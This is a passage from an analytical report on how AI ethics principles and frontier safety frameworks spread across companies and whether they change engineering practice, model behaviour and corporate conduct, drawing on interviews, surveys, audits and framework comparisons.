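Medicine has commercial pressures too, since hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many treatments, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests. This argument helps his opponents a little, because it implies that AI principles lack supporting institutions, which governments and companies could build. He himself proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that ethical codes affect behaviour when organisations embed them in their culture and enforce them.

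Elizabeth Seger offered a different defence in a 2022 commentary, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*. She conceded that high-level principles are a poor starting point for deriving rules, but argued that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI research. This influence is plausible but harder to check than compliance with a rule, because a culture can change for many other reasons. Newer AI laws partly address Mittelstadt's point about accountability, but they bind companies, and individual developers still have no licence to lose.

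His argument also helps narrow down how shared expertise could have made the lists alike. In DiMaggio and Powell's theory, normative pressure comes mainly from professions, so if AI developers don't form one, their common training is unlikely to explain much of the similarity. The ethicists, lawyers and policy staff who draft the principles are a more likely source, because there are fewer of them and they meet on the same committees.

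### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks are a better test than the older lists because few companies write them, the texts are longer, and some drafters named their sources.

The AI developer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. Its acknowledgements show that the idea came from ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, which posted its own account of what such a policy should contain a week later. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the broader framework, "which inspired our approach". In the policy itself, Anthropic also mentions emerging government policy as an influence.

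METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) credits much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. He was also one of the five initial trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*. Anthropic's board has to consult that trust before it changes the policy. The first framework is therefore a clear case of shared expertise, because Christiano was involved with both METR's proposal and Anthropic.

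METR's post set out five components and offered sample language for each:

- limits, the dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, the tests that would give early warning
- response, including a readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its commitments

Anthropic filled in this outline with AI Safety Levels loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Level 2, where Anthropic placed its models of the time, covers systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities not yet useful to an attacker. Level 3 covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that show some ability to act autonomously.

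OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out in December 2023 (MIRI, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, 2025). By then OpenAI could have read both Anthropic's policy and METR's sample language, and the British government was urging companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and said it would like all frontier developers to have such policies. Because all of this happened within about three months, we can't tell from the framework's date whether OpenAI was mainly copying Anthropic, drawing on METR's expertise or responding to the government.

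Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks that September, and another 13 companies had committed to producing one before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI published a draft. The deadline explains their timing better than imitation does, but it doesn't show where their content came from.

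The *Grading Rubric* also credits METR with a "crucial role in popularizing" these frameworks. METR still offers to help developers, and its *Published company policies* links to two example drafts alongside the companies' own texts. METR also produces the best-known comparison of these policies. Most of the elements METR counts correspond to the five components it recommended in 2023, so the comparison partly measures how widely METR's advice has spread.

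The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, issued a brief in 2024 on the components of a framework. The brief came after the first frameworks, so it can't have produced the original outline, though it may have helped to standardise it. Microsoft says in its framework that it will contribute to best practice through the Forum. Copying and shared expertise are hard to tell apart in such an association, because the experts who meet there work for competitors. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, drew on the Forum's work and concluded that the frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but differ in terminology, processes and implementation.

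### The same elements with different thresholds

The fullest account of those differences is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how companies manage AI risks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table below combines METR's December 2025 counts with examples from both comparisons. Model weights, in the fourth row, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

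| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 | How companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | OpenAI describes what a model can do; Google DeepMind refers to the harm it would add; xAI relies heavily on test scores |
| Tests of a model's full ability | 7 | OpenAI explains several methods; five companies make no such commitment |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Naver tests every three months or when performance rises sixfold; Microsoft at least every six months |
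| Security of model weights | 11 | Amazon names its encryption standards; xAI mentions only "appropriate" ones |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | G42 defines them in detail for three of its four levels; Google DeepMind lists some that it "may include" |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Amazon will withhold a model until its safeguards are adequate; OpenAI's leaders may accept the remaining risk |
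| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Microsoft will pause for any risk it can't sufficiently reduce; Meta's condition is a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| Accountability | 12 | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer; G42 has a governance board |

METR also counts a ninth element, a procedure for updating the framework, which all twelve companies have. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Amazon lacks only a condition for halting development, and Cohere has four of the nine.

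As with the older lists, the counts depend on what a researcher accepts as a match. METR doesn't count NVIDIA as having capability thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes five risk scores that NVIDIA uses to decide who must review a model. For G42, METR lists biological and cyber threats, and the safety report adds a third category, autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

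Companies' thresholds for biological weapons are similar in substance but worded differently. Several companies worry about a model that helps a relative beginner make a known weapon. Anthropic describes someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These look like separate attempts to define one danger that the drafters had all heard about, from each other or from the same biologists.

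*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies use different kinds of thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the previous version, although that version described the threshold as "not clear at present".

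Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into one unit, expected yearly harm. For each type of attack, the harm that AI adds is:

ΔH = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means with AI, and 0 means without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $360 million, so the model adds $160 million in harm.

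An evaluator using OpenAI's wording would look for the ability behind that increase, while one using Google DeepMind's would have to judge whether the increase itself is severe. One model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. How a company releases a model also matters, because freely downloadable weights expose it to more attackers than access for vetted customers does. Anterola's team describe their cyber figures as illustrative and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

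### Telling copying, expertise and a shared problem apart

METR's researchers supplied the original outline, and the first adopter acknowledged this. The evidence for other influences is weaker. Copying probably spread some of the details, and a shared technical problem explains much of why companies chose the threats they did, but how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

Some phrases suggest borrowing. OpenAI's first framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only if a model was at medium or below with safeguards in place. In its later framework, Microsoft uses the same four ratings and promises safeguards that keep a model at medium. Two companies could independently choose a four-step scale, but they are less likely to set the limit for release at the same step by chance. Still, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells access to its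 models, so their staff could have discussed the rule directly.

Anthropic and G42 both write about seeking outside expertise for "capability and safeguards assessments". G42 may have taken the phrase from Anthropic, or both may have got it from the same adviser.

Companies have mostly not adopted each other's strongest commitments, as they would have if they were copying whatever worked best. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks between 8 and 34 per cent of the available marks, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap is widest for governance, where the median is 20 per cent and the best combination would score 75 per cent. For example, only G42 has a formal management committee for risk, although any large company could set one up without a scientific breakthrough. The scores involve judgement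 and cover only what companies wrote down, but a gap this large suggests that the frameworks' general outline spread more easily than their demanding commitments.

The frameworks also share gaps. All twelve are weak on measures against losing control of an AI system. A shared technical problem explains this well, since researchers don't yet have reliable methods. But none of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all score zero on that criterion. Such a promise requires no new science, so a common interest in controlling bad news explains its absence better. That interest would produce the same omission whether or not the drafters had read each other's work.

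The threats mostly fit the idea of a shared problem. In METR's list, eleven of the twelve companies cover chemical or biological weapons. The exception is Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses and instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA also includes discrimination, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Both companies have taken discrimination, a concern of the older AI principles, and added it to a format designed for catastrophes.

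Some companies have also tied their duties to what competitors do. Stelling's team found clauses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that let the company consider rivals' weaker safeguards when judging its own. Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. METR's 2023 post had suggested a narrower exception. A developer could continue despite the danger if others were pressing ahead and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it should tell its employees, board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Whoever first proposed them, such clauses give companies a reason to watch one another and can make their standards fall together.

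Companies without frameworks provide a rough check on the theory that companies wrote them only because they faced the same problem. In December 2025, METR listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They also build general-purpose models and had made the same promise as the other signatories. Three of the six are Chinese, while none of the twelve companies that published frameworks is. This pattern fits the theory that the idea spread through a mainly American and British network of researchers, though the Chinese companies also answer to a different government and may record their safety testing in other documents.

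## Do the principles change what engineering teams do?

A company can copy the outline of a safety framework within weeks, but getting its engineers to run a test that might delay a product takes longer, and outsiders can rarely see whether it happens. Researchers have mostly studied this by interviewing company employees, especially those responsible for putting the principles into practice. They have also run some surveys but very few experiments.

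The studies suggest that a list of principles changes little by itself. Engineering teams test and document their systems more than they did in 2019, and people report more of this work where their employer also has specific policies and committed leaders. Nobody has shown how much of the increase the principles caused.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

One way to test a code of ethics is to show it to some developers and see whether they decide differently from the rest. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios. Seven were based on dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

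Participants imagined they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In a scenario based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, participants had to decide whether to write software that cheats on a test. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

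With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, roughly 27 percentage points or more among the professionals. If the code had changed the minds of one developer in ten, the experiment would probably have missed it. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague statement of values rather than with no guidance.

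Participants also only said what they would do at a fictional company, where no manager enforced the code. The experiment therefore lacked the supportive culture and enforcement that, according to the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, make codes effective. It is reasonable evidence that reading a professional code has no large immediate effect, but weak evidence about a company that spends years training people to follow one.

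Concrete examples may work better than codes of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. But McNamara and colleagues didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

### What got in the way between 2018 and 2023

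In the late 2010s, large technology companies began hiring staff to turn their principles into product decisions. Three groups of researchers interviewed these people. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, spoke to 17 of them, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, mostly with ethics staff. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023. Their findings predate some of the changes that later studies report.

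Ali and colleagues also spent about 40 hours observing public talks, conferences and webinars in the field, where they heard about product teams' work but did not watch it.

They found three main barriers: product launches, performance metrics and frequent reorganisations. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers controlled the time and staff available before then. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when collecting better data would have meant missing the launch date. One of Ahlawat's interviewees joined a major project three months before its release and learned that others would decide: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

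Metrics caused trouble because employees earned promotions by raising numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness seldom had a metric. When ethics staff recommended software for measuring bias, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no legal standard to give them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its platform down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to show this.

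Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on personal contacts, and they lost some of those contacts in each reorganisation. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Whether a team fixed a problem could depend on whether somebody there happened to care about it.

Some staff made more progress by avoiding the language of the principles. One of Ali's interviewees said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A researcher who looked for the official vocabulary in that company's meetings would have missed some of the ethics work.

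Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had more success measuring problems than getting teams to fix them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a launch, but fixing it may take months or require removing a feature. At one company, staff built a fairness metric into the system engineers use to compare versions of a product, but an interviewee said that persuading people to act on it was harder.

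Fairness could also be difficult to measure. Companies often lack data on their users' race or other characteristics, which much academic research on fairness assumes they have. Some teams used language, region or postcode as a substitute. A social media company instead tried to reduce differences between individual users' experiences, hoping this would also reduce differences between demographic groups. Its engineers could meet this target without anyone knowing whether a particular minority was better off.

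Ethics staff did change some products. In a dispute over a generative AI product, they wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to limit a feature it saw as a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Companies with more established programmes required a review before release, and product teams had to supply risk assessments and test results for it. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch, although product teams still had more power in many disputes.

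Legal risk was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that a lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any executive disagreement. But relying on the law narrowed the work. Some staff who had been working on explainability and users' control over their experience moved to compliance, and a product manager saw "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and skipping it carried no legal risk.

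Metcalf and colleagues trace these difficulties to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market will reward the best solutions. Companies with these beliefs tend to look for checklists and software tools that fit their usual way of working, and a completed checklist can make a question seem settled when it is still open.

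Metcalf's team also describe how practice itself can converge. Companies study one another's public scandals but rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. They therefore learn to avoid the failures that made the news and may all miss the same everyday harms. The team call this "blinkered isomorphism". The idea is plausible, though 17 interviews can't show how common it is.

These interviews explain well how a principle can fail to reach a product, but they are less useful for estimating how often that happens. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or other concerns, and those who talked may have been unusually frustrated or unusually committed. None of the three studies compared companies that had principles with similar companies that had none. In these accounts, a bias test that came too late to change a product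 looks like a failure, even though the company might not have run the test at all without its principles.

### What product managers report

Ethics staff tended to think that product managers had the power to decide. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about this in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 of them and surveying 303 people in product-related jobs. They presented the results that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Google funded the research, and Mittelstadt, the critic of AI principles, is a co-author.

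The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. Some assumed that another team had already checked a tool or a product. If engineers leave ethical decisions to the product manager, and the product manager leaves them to someone higher up, a problem can pass through a company without anyone deciding what to do about it.

In the survey, about 80 per cent of respondents reported at least one responsible practice. Practices that need specialists or a budget were less common than those one person can do alone, though training was an exception.

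| Practice | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar transparency work | 30.7% |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) | 14.2% |

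The respondents held a wide range of jobs. Only 49 per cent were product managers, and another 24 per cent worked in product marketing. The question was about what people do when they use generative AI tools, which includes drafting an email with a chatbot. Someone who uses AI only to draft emails has little reason to run an adversarial test, so the low figure doesn't show that companies rarely test the products they build.

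Teams' practices don't match how often values appear in published principles. Jobin's team found transparency in far more documents than privacy, but more of Smith's respondents protect privacy than document their data or models. Privacy laws are older and clearer than rules on transparency in AI, and one employee can keep customer data out of a chatbot without asking for money. The comparison is rough because the documents and the respondents come from different organisations, but it suggests that law and cost influence daily work more than the frequency of a value in the principles does.

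### Why an odds ratio of 14 doesn't mean fourteen times more likely

Smith and colleagues also asked whether each respondent's organisation had AI principles, a policy on generative AI, leaders committed to responsible AI, or clear incentives for it. They compared the answers with the practices respondents reported, controlling for company size and industry.

Respondents whose organisations had principles had higher odds of all eight practices, with odds ratios from 1.83 for protecting privacy to 7.06 for training. The odds ratios for having policies ranged from 2.20 for audits to 14.44 for adversarial testing. Leaders' commitment was also significantly associated with all eight practices, and incentives with six.

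The abstract's claim that some practices become "up to fourteen times more likely" is a misreading of the largest figure, which is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances when the event is very rare, but the two differ more as the event becomes more common.

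If 5 per cent of people at organisations without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds of doing it are 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for people at organisations with a policy. Those odds equal a chance of 0.76 divided by 1.76, or about 43 per cent, so the practice is between eight and nine times as common at organisations with a policy.

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumed starting rates.

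| Odds ratio | Assumed rate without the policy or principles | Rate with them | How many times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.44 | 2% | 23% | 11.4 |
| 14.44 | 5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| 14.44 | 10% | 62% | 6.2 |
| 7.06 | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| 1.83 | 40% | 55% | 1.4 |

An increase from 5 to 43 per cent would still be very large. But only 43 of the 303 respondents reported any adversarial testing, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 14.44.

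### Other explanations for the link

Even a precise ratio wouldn't show that principles change practice. Each respondent reported both the principles and the practices in the same questionnaire, and nobody checked either answer. People interested in responsible AI are more likely to know that their employer has principles, and probably also more likely to run tests. People who want to look responsible may overstate both.

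A made-up example shows how far this could go. Half of a survey's respondents are attentive. Of these, 80 per cent say their company has principles and 40 per cent report audits. Among the inattentive half, the figures are 40 and 10 per cent. Within each half, those who report principles are no more likely to report audits than those who don't. Across the whole sample, however, 30 per cent of the people who report principles also report audits, against 17.5 per cent of the others. The odds ratio is about 2, although principles had no effect on whether anyone reported audits.

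The smallest ratios in the survey could therefore come entirely from differences between respondents. A ratio of 7 or 14 is harder to explain this way because it would require much larger differences.

Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. About 77 per cent said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team, while 27 per cent said they faced no challenges. At least 12 people must have chosen both answers, unless the published table contains an error.

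Practices could also lead to principles. A company that already tests its systems may write a policy to record what it does, and its employees would then report both. A customer may also require a policy and a test in the same contract. Smith's team suspect that some conditions and practices are introduced together, for example when a company announces its principles and a training course at the same time. That could explain why training has the highest ratio for principles.

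The interviews offer some evidence that principles change what teams do. Product managers said principles help when leaders support them, because an employee who wants to slow a launch can point to something the company has already said. They also said principles are much easier to write than to apply. In the survey, 37 per cent named a lack of incentives as a challenge. Both Smith's and Ali's interviewees described workplaces that reward people for shipping products, so the incentive problem seems to have lasted.

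### What has changed since 2023

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They found that awareness had grown, companies had created more specialised jobs, and testing had become more routine.

In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for bias. Those who did sometimes found problems by chance or discussed them informally. Since 2023, researchers have more often found teams with established testing procedures and teams that look for bias while still deciding what to build. Documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint about metrics that Ali's team heard.

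Tools have spread as well. Microsoft, IBM and Google each produced free software for examining the fairness or behaviour of a model. Until about 2022, most practitioners in the studies knew little about such tools, but more recent studies describe people who use them to audit products and adapt them to their own work. Few teams used fairness checklists at first, but by 2024 Madaio and colleagues also found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to fit their projects.

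Part of this improvement could come from a change in whom researchers interview. A bias specialist interviewed in 2025 will describe more bias testing than an ordinary developer interviewed in 2019, even if ordinary developers haven't changed what they do. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023. They described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Their impressions are better evidence of a trend than a comparison between two groups, but they don't measure what the teams did.

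The old complaints persist. According to Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Only 54 of the papers date from before 2023, so even if all of those report this problem, at least 67 of the 107 later papers do too. More than 120 papers also report a lack of expertise or training, and more than 100 report that the available guidance and tools are too abstract for the work at hand.

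Poorly trained teams can run a test and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. A recruitment model can still infer sex from other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports club, so deleting the column may leave the bias in place and make it harder to measure. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to defend their model. Both groups did what a fairness principle seems to require but didn't achieve its intended result, which is an example of means-ends decoupling.

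The review contains some evidence that company texts reach employees. Several American and British practitioners said they realised that responsible AI mattered when their employer introduced internal policies on it. European practitioners more often traced their awareness to EU law, especially the data protection regulation, and Australian practitioners to their government's AI ethics principles. These texts can therefore make people aware of responsible AI, but as Deng's team point out, awareness doesn't give them the skills or time to act on it.

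Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Microsoft benefits from findings that industry practice is improving and that its own fairness tools are catching on. The review also discusses understaffed teams and superficial compliance at length, so it doesn't read as a defence of the industry. Still, researchers without ties to a large AI developer should check its account of progress.

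A more serious weakness is that the available research includes few experiments. Of the studies reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two used controlled experiments. The studies can therefore show what people say has changed, but can rarely separate the effect of principles from that of new laws, bad publicity or the release of ChatGPT. A company could learn more by introducing a testing rule in a randomly chosen half of its product teams a few months before the rest.

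The studies also provide little evidence about the companies that write frontier safety frameworks. Most are about older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants. Deng's team says researchers still need to study daily practice at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia.

### Documents that companies use to train models

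A principle on fairness usually has to pass through managers, ethics staff and engineers before it affects a product. Developers of large language models can apply principles more directly by using a written document to train the model itself. Anthropic does this with the constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI has a longer document, the Model Spec, and both describe how a model should behave towards its users. The Model Spec covers firm limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and character traits, such as empathy.

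Anthropic's researchers described their original method in 2022. First, a model answers a question, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices to build a scoring system and train the main model to produce answers that score well.

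Suppose someone asks how to appeal against a refused loan and the model replies with a lecture about saving money. If the document contains a principle against judgemental answers, the criticism step should catch the lecture and produce a plain explanation of the appeal. After training on thousands of such corrections, the model should tend to give the plain explanation on its first attempt. Product managers don't have to raise the issue each time, and a reorganisation doesn't undo the training.

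A developer can also base tests on the document or give it to the people who rate a model's answers. In all these cases, employees still decide which principles to include, how much weight to give them, and whether a model that breaks them is good enough to release.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It also said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Broad values may suit a model that can reason about unfamiliar situations, but they are harder to test because reasonable people can disagree about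 whether an answer shows "care".

Researchers can test a model against its written specification much more easily than they can observe an engineering team. *SpecEval* (2025) reports the first systematic audit of this kind, covering 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Software turned each specification into varied test cases, and language models judged how well each answer followed the text.

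Anthropic's models followed the specifications most closely overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Claude's constitution. OpenAI's models tended to do better on statements about avoiding judgemental refusals and presenting varied political opinions. The models mostly behaved as specified, with clear room for improvement.

An average of 84 per cent can hide large differences between principles. A model might nearly always avoid giving dangerous instructions but often flatter the user. The result also depends on the language model used as the judge, which may misread a vague principle or share the blind spots of the model it is assessing. The test cases may also be harder or easier than the questions people actually ask.

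Adherence also doesn't prove that the document caused the behaviour. A developer may write down what its model already does, much as a company may write a policy to describe its existing tests. To find out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the document and one without, and compare them. Developers can do this, but it is very expensive for anyone else.

The audit dates from September 2025. Since then, both companies have released several newer models, and OpenAI has revised its document. The 84 per cent is a useful first measurement, but customers can't use it to judge how closely the companies' current models follow the latest documents.

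These documents cover only part of what companies promise in their AI principles. They can influence how a chatbot talks about a loan, but they don't make a bank check whether its own lending model treats applicants fairly, or stop a developer from signing a particular contract. They may help companies that build on someone else's model. One product manager in Smith's interviews complained of not knowing what values had gone into the models on the market. The manager could find the intended values in a published constitution, but would still need up-to-date test results to know whether the model follows them.

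## Do companies do what their public commitments say?

Testing a model against its specification shows how the model behaves. Most corporate promises also concern the company's own conduct, such as who oversees its systems, what staff test before a release, and what it tells the public. Several outside research groups have scored companies on such promises. If similar principles reflected similar practice, companies with similar principles should get similar scores.

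Companies don't consistently do what their public commitments say. Sixteen companies that signed the same commitments scored between 13 and 83 per cent. But most of these scores measure what companies disclose, and how much a company publishes doesn't necessarily show how good its work is. Scores also vary widely on the few indicators based on direct observation of conduct, so differences in reporting probably don't explain the whole range.

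### An early check on 24 companies

De Laat (2021) ran an early version of this test in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*. He identified 24 companies that built their own AI and had committed to principles, 19 through their own statements and five only by joining the Partnership on AI. The 19 statements were very similar. All covered fairness, 18 covered transparency or explainability, and 16 covered at least four of the five principles de Laat considered central (those two plus security, privacy and accountability).

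He then searched the web for signs that the companies had put the principles into practice. He concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and open-sourcing software tools, and were not guilty of ethics washing. Microsoft, Google and IBM fit this description, as all three released free tools of this kind.

Three out of 24 may be an undercount, because a web search finds published software much more easily than internal work. A maker of medical equipment could test its systems carefully without releasing a tool. A downloadable tool proves that somebody did the work, but not that the company used it on its own products. De Laat's sample also left out Chinese companies and those that publish mainly in languages other than English.

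### What nearly 3,000 companies disclose

Most companies that use AI are outside the technology industry. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banks to energy producers. A large language model processed their annual reports, policies and websites and filled in a questionnaire, entering an answer only where a document contained explicit evidence and recording anything ambiguous as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

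The percentages have different bases, so the table gives the base for each one and the approximate number of companies it represents.

| Finding | Share | Base | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate an AI strategy | 43.7% | All 2,972 | 1,299 |
| Align it with a formal framework | 13% | All 2,972 | 386 |
| Name the EU AI Act as a framework | 53% | Those with a framework | 205 |
| Show no policy for checking the quality of training data | 76% | Those with a strategy | 987 |
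| Report a human oversight policy | 12.4% | All 2,972 | 369 |
| Report no AI impact assessment | 72% | All 2,972 | 2,136 |
| Report a human oversight policy | 28.7% | The 836 that report an assessment | 240 |

The 53 per cent figure for the EU AI Act represents only about 7 per cent of the whole sample. The Act is a law, so a company that sells AI systems in the EU has to follow it whether or not the company names the Act as a framework.

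The figure to use for the share of companies that follow a framework is 13 per cent. Some summaries, including Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*, give 10 per cent. Somebody probably rounded 13 per cent down to "one in ten", the phrase in the announcement on the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice* page, and others turned it back into a percentage. One page of the full report gives 28.7 per cent for the same finding, but the text below it says that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework. The 28.7 per cent figure is for human oversight, as in the last row of the table.

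For particular kinds of impact assessment, it is less clear which companies the percentages are a share of. The report's summary gives the figure for human rights assessments as 7 per cent of the 836 companies that conduct any impact assessment, or about 59 companies. A later page treats it as a share of all companies, or about 208. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler 2026) uses the smaller base for data protection assessments (18 per cent) and privacy assessments (14 per cent). But the five kinds with published figures add up to only about 55 per cent, so on the smaller base more than two-fifths of the 836 companies would have to conduct some other kind. The larger base is therefore more likely. Even 59 looks high, because the World Benchmarking Alliance found no comprehensive human rights assessment among 200 technology companies. Some companies may be using the term loosely.

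Fowler, who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, also writes that 72 per cent of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the data show only that these companies don't report any.

Companies mention values and senior oversight much more often than procedures. Forty per cent report oversight by a board or committee, and 31 per cent report a team or other resource for AI governance, but only 2.7 per cent report a formal registry of the AI models they use. In an earlier round covering 1,000 companies, Thomson Reuters reported that 71 per cent of those with an AI strategy used words such as "ethical", "safe" or "trustworthy". This pattern is consistent with decoupling, but it is also how companies normally write annual reports, since shareholders expect to read about the board and few ask about a model registry.

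Companies that report an impact assessment are nearly five times as likely to report a human oversight policy as companies that don't (28.7 per cent against about 6 per cent). Perhaps companies that adopt one practice tend to adopt the other, or perhaps companies that write thorough reports mention more of everything.

### Sixteen signatures on one text

The White House commitments of 2023 offer a cleaner comparison because the signatories accepted nearly identical terms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the original 15 companies and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if these documents showed that it had done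 what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
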